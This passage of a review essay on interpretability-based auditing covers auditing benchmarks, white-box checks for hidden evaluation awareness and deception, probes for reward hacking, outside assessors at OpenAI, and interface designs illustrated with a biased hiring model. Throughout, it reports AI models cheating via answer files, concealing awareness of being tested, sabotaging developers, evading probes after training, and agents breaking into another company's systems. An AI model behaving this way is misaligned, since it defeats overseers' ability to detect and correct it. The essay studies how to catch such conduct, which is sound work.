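This suggests that a better agent wouldn't close the whole gap. It would probably use its tools more often and choose better prompts, but if an output only lists what was active at the same time, the agent still has to guess the cause. Steering or patching could test the guess, but the experiment excluded both because they would have let the agent come close to getting the answer by running it. It is also easier to predict a visible behaviour from the conversation alone than to find a hidden one that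 way, so these tools might still help a strong agent in an auditing game.

Stronger agents' results can depend heavily on the background material they receive. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri with GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 as auditors, without planted behaviours or white-box tools, and varied only this material. Giving the auditor records of the model's behaviour on a related test raised the average score for reward hacking in all four pairings of auditor and model, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10. The summary of that test alone produced most of the effect. In another pairing, giving the auditor a real software project to draw on lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3. A difference between two tools in AuditBench could likewise depend partly on how the auditor's instructions describe each tool.

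### Human auditors

The gap might be smaller for people, who can recognise a familiar kind of cheating and keep track of a long investigation. It could also be larger. AuditBench's tools return long blocks of text, which an agent can read in seconds but a person can't. People can also be misled by noise, as the data scientists who accepted false charts in 2020 were, and they ignore tools they find difficult.

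In the most relevant recent test, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an agent together examined three models that would sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. They identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models. Including harmless models improves on AuditBench, because an auditor can't pass by suspecting every model. However, the saboteurs weren't trained to hide what they were doing, and five models are too few to tell which tools were responsible for the result.

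AuditBench could support a larger test with people, because it has 14 behaviours and each person could investigate one model for each. They would use a tool on seven of the models and only chat with the other seven, without learning the answers between audits. If the tool raised success from 35.5% to 58.0%, 11 people would usually be enough to detect the difference, since that would take about 75 audits in each condition. Detecting the white-box tools' gain from 40.2% to 46.9% would take about 850 audits in each condition, or more than 120 people. The participants would have to be auditors who hadn't read the paper, since it lists all 14 behaviours.

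## Use in real audits and in running products

Unlike an auditing game, an audit of a real model has no known answer to check the findings against. Most of the evidence on real use comes from companies' reports on their own work. These reports can show which tools people chose and what they found, but not how much they missed.

### Audits before release

AI companies publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and the safety tests that informed its release. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it "experimented with interpretability methods", including activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features, during its alignment assessment. The assessment covered reward hacking, sabotage and evaluation awareness (whether the model can tell it is being tested), among other things. The card calls the methods practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour,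 a more modest claim than saying they can show that a model is safe.

The rigged calculator problem, which researchers ran on the same model, illustrates how the two kinds of evidence complement each other. The conversation showed that Opus 4.6 had ignored the tool's result, and the attribution graph suggested that the model had already worked out the answer. A behavioural test could check this explanation with sums that the model can't do without the tool. If the explanation is right, the model should report the tool's number.

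The case for white-box methods is stronger when auditors are looking for evaluation awareness. A model might decline to blackmail an engineer because it has noticed the test, and its reply could look the same if it hadn't. A behavioural test can count only the cases where the model mentions its suspicion. According to Noqta's *Anthropic Translates Claude's Thoughts Into Plain English With Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audit of Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

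The transcript can't confirm such descriptions. The method misses some awareness, since on the blackmail test it found less than the model had openly stated. It is harder to estimate how often the method reports awareness that isn't there, but auditors could also run the verbalizer on ordinary customer conversations. If its descriptions mentioned testing in 20% of the test transcripts and 15% of the ordinary ones, most of the mentions would probably be noise. Even a true description doesn't show whether the awareness changed what the model did. To find out, auditors could suppress the awareness by steering and run the test again.

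For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to look for signs of deception, manipulation and evaluation awareness. An outside summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, says that Anthropic trained the autoencoder on activations from about two thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic used a snapshot of the model from post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It then used gradients to identify the features that mattered causally. These features had labels including "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

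A "strategic manipulation" feature could be active only because the model has noticed that the user is manipulating someone, though the transcript will often show whether this is the case. The features may be most useful for deciding which transcripts to read, because an auditor with 10,000 transcripts can start with the 50 in which "avoiding suspicion" was most active. But the features could miss some problems because of the layer they come from. Verbalizers applied at a similar depth missed the scoring errors that another model had learned to exploit.

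Anthropic used similar methods again for Claude Opus 4.7, so they seem to have become a regular part of its audits. It is less clear how much they affect the conclusions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, concludes that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties", which is broad enough that it has to combine many kinds of test. For each white-box finding, readers need to know what conversations with the model had already shown, what examining its internals added, and whether the finding changed any decision about the release.

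Anthropic trained these models, earns money from selling them, and chose the tools and the cases to publish. It has still published unflattering results, such as the models' unspoken awareness of being tested. But readers can learn little about how often the tools work from a few successful investigations unless they also know how many failed. And if a verbalizer, an investigator agent and the model under audit are all Claude models, they may share the same blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods.

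### Probes as a first filter

Engineers who run a product have too many conversations to read, and they may need to stop a bad one while it is in progress. Probes suit this task because they use activations the model has already computed, so they add little cost. Running a second language model of similar size on every conversation could roughly double the cost. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic already uses probes as guardrails to flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user.

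Goodfire, the company behind Ember, has built probes for reward hacking. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies this behaviour and that probes can detect it in real time. The title claims more than a probe can show, because the signal might occur when the model recognises it is cheating, or only when it is in a situation where cheating is possible, such as having access to a file of answers. Sessions in which the model had access to such a file but did not use it would help to distinguish these explanations.

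Even an accurate probe produces mostly false alarms when bad sessions are rare. As an illustration, take a probe that catches 94% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 8.7% of safe ones, in a product where 1 session in 1,000 is bad. Out of 100,000 sessions, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bad sessions | 94 | 6 |
| 99,900 safe sessions | 8,691 | 91,209 |

The probe is useful as a first filter, even though only about 1 in 93 of the sessions it flags is bad. It cuts the number of sessions to review from 100,000 to 8,785 and keeps 94 of the 100 bad ones. Among the sessions it doesn't flag, only about 1 in 15,000 is bad.

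A language model could then read the flagged sessions. If the probe costs $51 per 1,500 sessions and the language model costs $233, having the model read all 100,000 sessions would cost about $15,500. Running the probe on every session and the model only on the flagged ones would cost about $4,800. If the model recognised 90% of the bad sessions it read and wrongly flagged 1% of the safe ones, it would pass on about 85 real cases and 87 false ones. A person could read those 172 sessions in a few days.

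This calculation optimistically assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. A security engineer testing their own company's defences asks many of the same questions as an attacker, so one conversation could easily mislead both the probe and the language model. The second check also can't catch the six bad sessions that the probe missed.

The share of real flags depends heavily on how common the behaviour is:

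| Bad sessions | Real flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 94 | 8,691 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 940 | 8,613 | 9.8% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,400 | 7,830 | 54.6% |

A probe could be much more informative during training, where a model may try to cheat on a tenth of its tasks, than in a finished product, where it rarely does. An engineer who moved a probe from training to the product without accounting for this difference would overestimate how often its alerts were correct.

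An auditor can't report a flag as a finding when 92 out of 93 are false. Counting the flags doesn't help much either. If the model had no bad sessions, the probe would still flag about 8,700 of the 100,000, and chance would typically move that number up or down by about 90. With 100 bad sessions, the expected number is 8,785. The difference is smaller than the ordinary variation, so the auditor couldn't tell from the total whether the model had ever misbehaved. The auditor would have to use the probe only to find sessions to check, and rely on their transcripts as evidence of the behaviour.

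### When engineers train against a probe

Goodfire has also used probes to change models. Booth describes a paper from November 2026 in which the company gave models maths puzzles and a file with the answers, and told them not to open the file. Ordinary training, which rewarded only success, taught the models to look in the file almost every time. Goodfire's technique uses a probe to reward models for how they reach an answer as well as for getting it right. Goodfire says this sharply reduces cheating, but has tested it only on models about 1/300th the size of the largest systems. The company predicts that larger models will represent concepts more cleanly, which would make the signals easier to read.

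This technique creates a new version of the conflict between editing a model and keeping an untouched record. Training that penalises whatever triggers a probe can produce a model that no longer cheats, or one that cheats in a way the probe doesn't detect. The probe wouldn't be triggered in either case, so an auditor who relied on it couldn't tell which had happened. Behavioural tests could help, for instance by checking a log to see whether the model opened the answer file. An auditor could also use a second probe that the engineers never trained against, but if it resembles the first, the model may have learned to avoid both.

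Another way to deal with bad behaviour is to find its source. Ai2, a research institute that publishes open models, reported in September 2026 that Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour to individual examples in Ai2's post-training data. Goodfire then tested targeted fixes that kept the broader improvements from that training. This kind of result is useful to engineers because it identifies something they can change. The work depended on Ai2 making its post-training data and methods public. Other researchers could repeat it and look for cases that Goodfire left out, which they can't do for a closed model. As with Anthropic's cards, both organisations benefit from reporting a success, and one successful project isn't enough to tell how often the approach fails.

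### Goodfire inside OpenAI

OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards. Three, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, are research groups that evaluate AI systems. The fourth, Goodfire, will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its own platform to analyse model internals.

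Goodfire's task is to monitor training runs, debug unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. The Chinese news report *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, from IT之家, says the work centres on "model forensics". This means analysing a model's internal computations during training to find known risks and anomalies that conventional monitoring might miss.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI calls its own researchers the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns. OpenAI announced the work as an assessment, but by the definitions used so far, it mainly serves engineers and researchers. The blogger thezvi says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that it looks a lot like contract work.

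Such work may do more for safety than a report would, because the people who read the findings can act on them the same day. But it serves a different purpose from an audit. If Goodfire finds a feature for deception during a training run and helps OpenAI remove it, OpenAI gets a better model. The public learns about the case only if Goodfire publishes it, and even then can't tell what else Goodfire found. Helping with the repair would also give Goodfire a conflict of interest if it later had to audit the model.

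The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand what had caused a series of security breaches. According to IT之家, the price under discussion was more than four times Goodfire's valuation in February. The talks ended without a deal, partly because Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more if it stayed independent and had several AI developers as customers. Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025.

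A company that hopes to sell to every major developer has a reason to avoid embarrassing one of them, but it also needs a reputation for finding real faults. These interests are a reason to want someone without a stake in the method to repeat Goodfire's important results, though they don't show that the results are wrong.

### What outside assessors can see

Anthropic had earlier pledged to host independent evaluators with access like an employee's, and on 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI also links its programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which it accepted independent assessments of its safety controls.

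The four assessors will see different things. The table follows the terms that thezvi quotes and the description from ITPro:

| Assessor | What it will examine | What OpenAI will provide |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems |
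| Goodfire | Training runs, through the model's internals | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples from checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents |

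A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. Checkpoint access isn't necessarily white-box access, because someone may be able to send the model prompts but not read its activations. Only Goodfire's role is explicitly about model internals. METR's terms mention sampling from checkpoints, which suggests it will study their outputs. Apollo and Transluce will also receive the tools and computing power they need for independent testing, which could include reading activations, but the quoted terms don't guarantee it.

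If that reading is right, the assessor with the clearest access to internals reports first to OpenAI, while those with a stronger duty to inform the public may have to rely mostly on outputs and records. Transluce can still do much of its work by reading OpenAI's tests, since it is judging whether they cover deception, manipulation and reward hacking well enough. Apollo has a harder task, which includes assessing the claim that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. Activations would be useful evidence on this, because a model may not write down all of its reasoning.

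Earlier assessments had similar limits. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, AI companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought (the text models write while working through a problem). This is more than customers see, but it is still black-box evidence. The companies also approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

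РБК-Україна's *OpenAI шукає загрози у власному ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, says that Anthropic has given METR researchers employee-level access. This could include the company's interpretability tools, depending on which employees the company has in mind, since interpretability researchers may work with activations every day and sales staff do not. It is therefore unclear from that phrase whether METR's researchers can run a sparse autoencoder. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that assessors examine model alignment, the monitoring of internal AI agents, and those agents' permissions and security controls. Assessors could study the monitoring and the controls without white-box tools. For alignment, a commitment to provide access would be clearer if it named activations and weights.

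### People, time and publication

Critics have said more about access to people than about access to activations. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee.

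This matters for white-box audits too, because the tools work much better when assessors know what to look for. An assessor who hears that one checkpoint behaved oddly on database tasks can choose relevant prompts and features, while one who doesn't may run 50 general prompts and find nothing. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

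Some of the strongest critics have their own disputes with OpenAI. According to thezvi, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said publicly that the arrangement makes it easy to hide things. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a similar argument and discloses that the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. But the critics' main factual points, such as OpenAI's right to choose which staff Apollo may interview, come from the published terms.

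Time is another limit. Transluce will have six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo will have a team of six people for four months. GovAI recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter. Time was short in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Mother Jones reports that the three outside investigators had six days on site in total and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said that the agents' outputs often left out key details or were wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. This is a rare account of investigator agents in a real case, and the problems resemble those they had in AuditBench. Giving such agents activations to read as well would add more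 material without improving their judgement.

Publication terms also determine how much of a white-box finding becomes public. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Activations and features from an unreleased model are likely to count as confidential, so assessors might report signs of deception inside a model but leave out the measurements other researchers would need to check the finding.

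Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security hole that attackers could use. But if the fix involves more training, other assessors could repeat the original test only if OpenAI kept the earlier checkpoint and let them use it.

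## Designs that serve several audiences from one system

A white-box finding may pass from the person who made it to engineers, then to auditors, and then to a decision-maker, and each can use a different amount of detail. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini report that people often misinterpret a model's behaviour when they explain it to one another at work. One participant who worked in healthcare said "I want interpretability for everyone", meaning both medical experts and the people who build the models.

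Designers can try to serve several audiences with one system in at least four ways: a simple view that users can expand for more detail, a shared platform with several front ends, a conversation that adapts to the user, and output written for an AI agent that reports to people. A single example makes these easier to compare.

### A biased hiring recommendation

Huang and colleagues imagine a tool called Causal Auditor for auditing hiring decisions. A language model that screens résumés might output a recommendation against interviewing an applicant, with the explanation that she "demonstrates limited leadership potential". That explanation may have little to do with how the model produced the recommendation. The tool would show which parts of the résumé influenced the explanation and which features were active on those parts. It would also let the user compare two résumés that differ in only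 one suspicious detail.

In this case, the name of the applicant's college activates a feature labelled "women's colleges". That alone doesn't show bias, because a model can detect a detail without using it. An investigator makes two versions of each of 200 résumés, one with a women's college and one with a mixed college of similar size and reputation. The model recommends interviews for 120 of the mixed-college versions but only 90 of the women's-college versions. In 34 pairs it rejects only the women's-college version, and in four it rejects only the mixed-college one. Switching off the feature changes 20 of the 34 rejections to interview recommendations, but also changes the advice on six mixed-college résumés.

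A short version of this finding could leave out important limits. Something other than the feature must explain the remaining 14 rejections. The feature's label could be wrong, since the feature might respond to a few famous names and not to women's colleges in general. The model rejected 110 women's-college versions in total, and the college made the difference in only 31% of them. To find out whether it did for this applicant, someone would have to change the college on her résumé and run the model again.

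### Progressive disclosure

Progressive disclosure dates back to the Xerox Star, an early computer with a graphical interface, and to early word processors. Their designers hid advanced controls so that beginners would make fewer mistakes. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, applied the idea to explanations after two studies of the E-meter, a program that rates how positive a piece of writing is by adding up weights for individual words. One version showed only the overall rating, while the other also coloured each word by its weight.

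In the first study, 74 people used both versions. They expected the coloured version to be more accurate, but after trying both, exactly half preferred it. About a quarter of those who preferred the simple version said that it took the whole text into account, but both versions used the same model. The colours also exposed mistakes that the overall rating did not show. For example, one person had written "isolated" to express their most negative thought, but the program marked the word as unimportant.

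After a second study, with 12 students, Springer and Whittaker proposed a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" The first press would show a one-sentence explanation, the second would show the few most influential words, and later presses would add more words and details of the training data. They based this design on their two studies but didn't test it.

The hiring tool could have four levels:

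| Level | What the user sees | Who would probably stop here | What is still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model's advice, with a warning that it may depend on the applicant's college | Recruiter | How often the college makes a difference |
| 2 | The 20 rejections that switching off the feature reverses, and the six other changes | Engineer | Features that the investigator tried and dropped |
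| 3 | All 200 pairs of résumés and a log of every test | Auditor | The activations behind each result |
| 4 | Raw activations and the texts behind the feature's label | Researcher | Anything that nobody recorded |

The main danger is that people will stop at the first level and think too highly of the system, as some E-meter users did. Springer and Whittaker see some benefit in hiding errors at first, because it helps beginners form a rough idea of how a system works. But in hiring this could do harm, because a recruiter who sees a warning on one résumé may assume that the model treated all the others fairly, even if nobody tested them. Marking those résumés "not tested" would help.

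People also have to open the other levels. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that alerts ordinary users to manipulative language in a chatbot's messages. In early tests, people used it less when reaching the information took more effort. One participant found "going deeper" useful but thought the same detail for every message would be "a lot". Participants also preferred to see manipulative words highlighted in the message itself. For the recruiter, this suggests highlighting the college's name in the résumé instead of explaining the problem in a separate panel. PatchLens puts its caveats next to its results because, as Lincroft and colleagues argue, people won't otherwise read the two together.

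The engineer or the auditor could check the recruiter's warning against the 200 pairs, but checking the feature's label would probably require a researcher. The recruiter could change the college on the résumé and rerun the model without knowing anything about features, so the first level should include a button for this.

### One platform with several front ends

A shared platform keeps the model and the measurements in one place and gives each group its own interface. NDIF, a remote service for studying large open models, already works this way. It runs both the experiments researchers write in Python and those novices set up in PatchLens, on models as large as Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct.

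Lincroft and colleagues tried a programming notebook and then PatchLens with different groups of philosophy students. But the groups had different tasks and answered different questions, so their results don't show how much the new front end helped.

Neuronpedia also serves several audiences. It hosts feature pages and Circuit Tracer, which are mainly useful to people who know what a feature is, and Assistant Axis, which only requires a visitor to compare two versions of a chat. Huang and colleagues say Neuronpedia's demonstrations aim to give users an intuition for a model's behaviour and the method.

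*Interpretative Interfaces* (Benabdallah, 2026) proposes another front end, a browser tool for non-experts that uses TransformerLens to run GPT-2. The tool is still at the prototype stage. Users would pick a token, follow it through the layers on a two-dimensional map and add notes, much as medieval readers annotated manuscripts. Benabdallah is collecting different ways to draw the layers, including grids, strata and constellations, and argues that no single one is correct because each affects what people notice. If so, two groups using different front ends could draw different conclusions from the same activations, even if both displays were accurate.

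For the hiring model, the front ends might look like this:

| User | Front end | What the user sees | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Python notebook | Activations for all 400 versions of the résumés | Any guide to which results matter |
| Engineer | Test page with a switch for each feature | How each switch changes the advice | Effects on résumés outside the test set |
| Auditor | Protected copy of the model, with a log | The 200 pairs, and a way to run new ones | Reasons for choices that nobody wrote down |
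| Recruiter | Résumé page | The advice with the feature on and off | Bias that doesn't depend on this feature |

The page could mislead the recruiter into thinking that the college didn't matter if the advice stays the same with the feature off. Of the 90 women's-college versions that the model would still reject with the feature off, 14 would get an interview with the other college. An auditor could find these cases by changing the colleges, as long as both front ends use the same version of the model.

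The ability to check one another's results is the best argument for a shared platform, but any fault in the shared part affects everyone. If the platform reads activations from the wrong layer, the results in all four front ends will be consistent but wrong. The auditor should therefore repeat a sample of the measurements with separate software.

A platform also makes its users dependent on whoever runs it, and Lincroft and colleagues acknowledge that not every project can rely on a remote service. An employer might reasonably refuse to send applicants' résumés to a remote server. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who built NDIF, warn that wider access to a model's internals may help people exploit its vulnerabilities. For example, an applicant who learned which features raise the score could fill a résumé with phrases that activate them. The employer may therefore want to give the four groups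 different permissions as well as different displays.

### Correctness and ease of use

Dumas argues that nnterp, the library that gives different models the same names for their parts, shows that the tradeoff between correctness and ease of use is "not fundamental". Dumas uses "correctness" to mean getting the same numbers as a model's original code, and "ease of use" to mean writing an experiment once and running it on many models. These goals are compatible because renaming a layer doesn't change its output. The original names still work too, so nnterp offers programmers a kind of progressive disclosure, in which they can use its short commands for common tasks and NNsight's for everything else.

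The claim is convincing for names, but some of nnterp's other conveniences have drawbacks. The library can report how likely a model is to give a certain answer, but it uses only the tokens that could begin that answer. For "Lyon", these might include "Ly", which could also begin "Lydia". Researchers who know this can choose answers that avoid the ambiguity. Reading attention probabilities requires a slower version of the model's code, and nnterp can't yet read them for every model it supports.

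The larger limitation is that Dumas designed nnterp for a single audience, researchers who write Python. They can use the exact activations, so a more convenient way to get them has few drawbacks. A recruiter can't use the activations, so someone has to turn them into a sentence such as "the advice may depend on the applicant's college", and nnterp's tests can't show whether that sentence is true. The library is good evidence that programmers can easily get correct measurements, but it provides little evidence on whether an explanation can stay correct as it passes from a researcher to a recruiter.

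### A conversation that adapts to the user

Another option is to let each person ask questions. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, want models to help people understand them, as a good teacher would. They define agentic interpretability as a process in which the model takes the initiative in explaining, develops the explanation over several turns, and keeps track of what the user knows. The user should also gradually understand the model better.

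Kim and colleagues' examples are hypothetical, but some of what they describe already exists. A chatbot that remembers that someone has never heard of gravitational waves can adjust its later explanations. In earlier research, grandmasters learned new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero. Kim and colleagues imagine a version that talks to players, finds out what they understand and sets puzzles just beyond their ability.

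If all four users asked the hiring model why it had rejected the applicant, it might answer them differently:

- **The recruiter** learns that the college may have counted against the applicant, and gets an offer to rerun the résumé with another college.
- **The engineer** gets an offer to switch off the feature and test the 200 pairs again.
- **The auditor** gets the two interview rates, 60% and 45%, and a list of tests that nobody has run.
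- **The researcher** gets the feature's number and layer, and a suggestion to see how it responds to men's colleges.

But the same model gave "limited leadership potential" as its explanation earlier, and it might only repeat that more persuasively. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models have little understanding of why they perform well on some tasks and badly on others. The model would at least need access to the investigator's measurements, and users would need a way to check its answers against them.

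Kim and colleagues warn that their approach is less suitable for high-stakes safety work with models that might be deceptive. A conversation covers only what comes up, so it can miss important behaviour, and a deceptive model could steer the user away from it. They recommend methods that examine the model's internals directly for such audits. A recruiter shouldn't rely on the conversation alone either, because even an honest model could miss things and the stakes are high for an applicant who loses an interview.

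They also suggest combining the two approaches in "open-model surgery", where a researcher changes a model's internals during the conversation and asks it to explain the effects. Suppose the engineer switches off the "women's colleges" feature and the advice changes to "interview", but the model still answers that the college played no part. The contradiction would show that its explanation is unreliable. The recruiter couldn't run this test without access to the internals, but could still test the résumé with another college.

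Conversations also make it harder for people to compare what they learned. The auditor and the recruiter would have different transcripts, and so would two auditors who worded their questions differently. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a summary report at the end for people to check and improve. That would give everyone something to discuss, but the report could repeat the model's mistakes. The auditor would also need the full transcript and the measurements.

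Letting a model adapt to its audience also carries a risk. Kim and colleagues note that a model's picture of the user can affect its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways. The model might give the recruiter a milder version of the finding than the auditor, and neither would notice unless they compared transcripts. Benabdallah objects to explanations more generally, because users tend to accept a system's account of itself as authoritative instead of investigating for themselves.

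Asking people to predict what the model will do is one way to test whether a conversation has worked. Kim and colleagues propose testing users on new examples. The recruiter could read 20 new résumés and predict the model's advice on each. If the conversation improved those predictions, the recruiter would have learned something true about the model, even if parts of its explanation were wrong.

### Output written for AI agents

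People may not need to read a tool's output if an AI agent reads it and reports to them. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *AGENTIC-IMODELS* that most interpretability tools suit people better than agents, partly because the tools rely on charts. They had coding agents design small prediction models for tables of data. The agents tried to make each model accurate and easy for a language model to understand from a printed description.

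To measure the second quality, Singh and colleagues gave a language model only the description and asked questions about the prediction model. For example, a description might contain this equation:

y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01

If x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0, the correct answer is 5.97. The coding agents could use 43 of the 200 questions during development. On the other 157, the language model answered 71% correctly for one of the new designs and 17% for TabPFN, an existing method whose predictions were slightly more accurate.

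Singh and colleagues then gave ten of the new designs to four data-analysis agents and tested the agents on 13 datasets, each with a research question that experts had already analysed. The agents' average scores rose by 8% to 73%, and the strongest agent gained least. Pointing the agents to existing packages instead had little effect. On a dataset about mortgages, the new designs helped agents identify a small effect of gender, similar to what an auditor would look for in hiring. However, GPT-4o graded all these analyses and had also answered most of the questions used to develop the designs.

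These designs work on tables, not on a network's internals. To use them here, an engineer could make a table with a row for each of the 400 versions of the résumés. The columns would contain the strengths of the main features and the hiring model's score for the applicant. An agent would read the fitted equation, run further tests and write four reports:

- **The researcher** gets the equation, the table and the code.
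- **The engineer** gets an estimate of how much the feature lowers the score, and a list of the résumés it affects most.
- **The auditor** gets the interview rates, the agent's log and the tests it left out.
- **The recruiter** gets a short paragraph about the applicant.

A printed equation may be simpler than the model it describes, so information can be lost before the agent reads it. One of the new designs makes predictions with bent lines but prints a single slope for each input. Suppose the "women's colleges" feature has no effect up to a strength of 1, and then lowers the score by 8 points for each further unit. If strengths of 0, 1, 2 and 3 are equally common, the best straight line has a slope of −5.6. The agent would report that a strength of 1 lowers an applicant's score by 5.6 points, although it has no effect.

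Some designs also inflated their development scores by printing answers to the development questions in their descriptions. They did much worse on questions the coding agents hadn't seen. An auditor who looked only at the development score would have thought these descriptions were unusually clear.

The agent may then lose more when it writes its reports. In AuditBench, agents often failed to use good evidence or misunderstood it. The recruiter would have no way to tell if that happened here. The engineer or the researcher could check the equation by running the prediction model on chosen inputs. The auditor could do this too, but only with access to the code as well as the agent's report. Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their measure reflects what people can understand. If a description suits agents but is hard for people to read, an agent's mistakes will be harder for people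 to catch.

### No test on two audiences

A search found no studies that gave the same interpretability interface to two of these audiences and compared the results. Lincroft and colleagues built PatchLens on a platform that researchers use, but tested it only on non-experts. Singh and colleagues tested their designs on AI agents, not people. Benabdallah plans workshops for scientists, educators, artists and researchers. These could show how different groups react to the same prototype, but they are meant to improve the design, not to measure how well it works for each group.

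In a controlled test of the hiring example, recruiters and auditors could use the same system to examine a mix of true and false findings. In a false finding, the feature might have the wrong label or no effect on the model's advice. If 60% of recruiters and 30% of auditors accepted a particular false finding, about 42 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The study should also include recruiters and auditors who use separate tools designed for them, to show whether the shared system serves either group worse.
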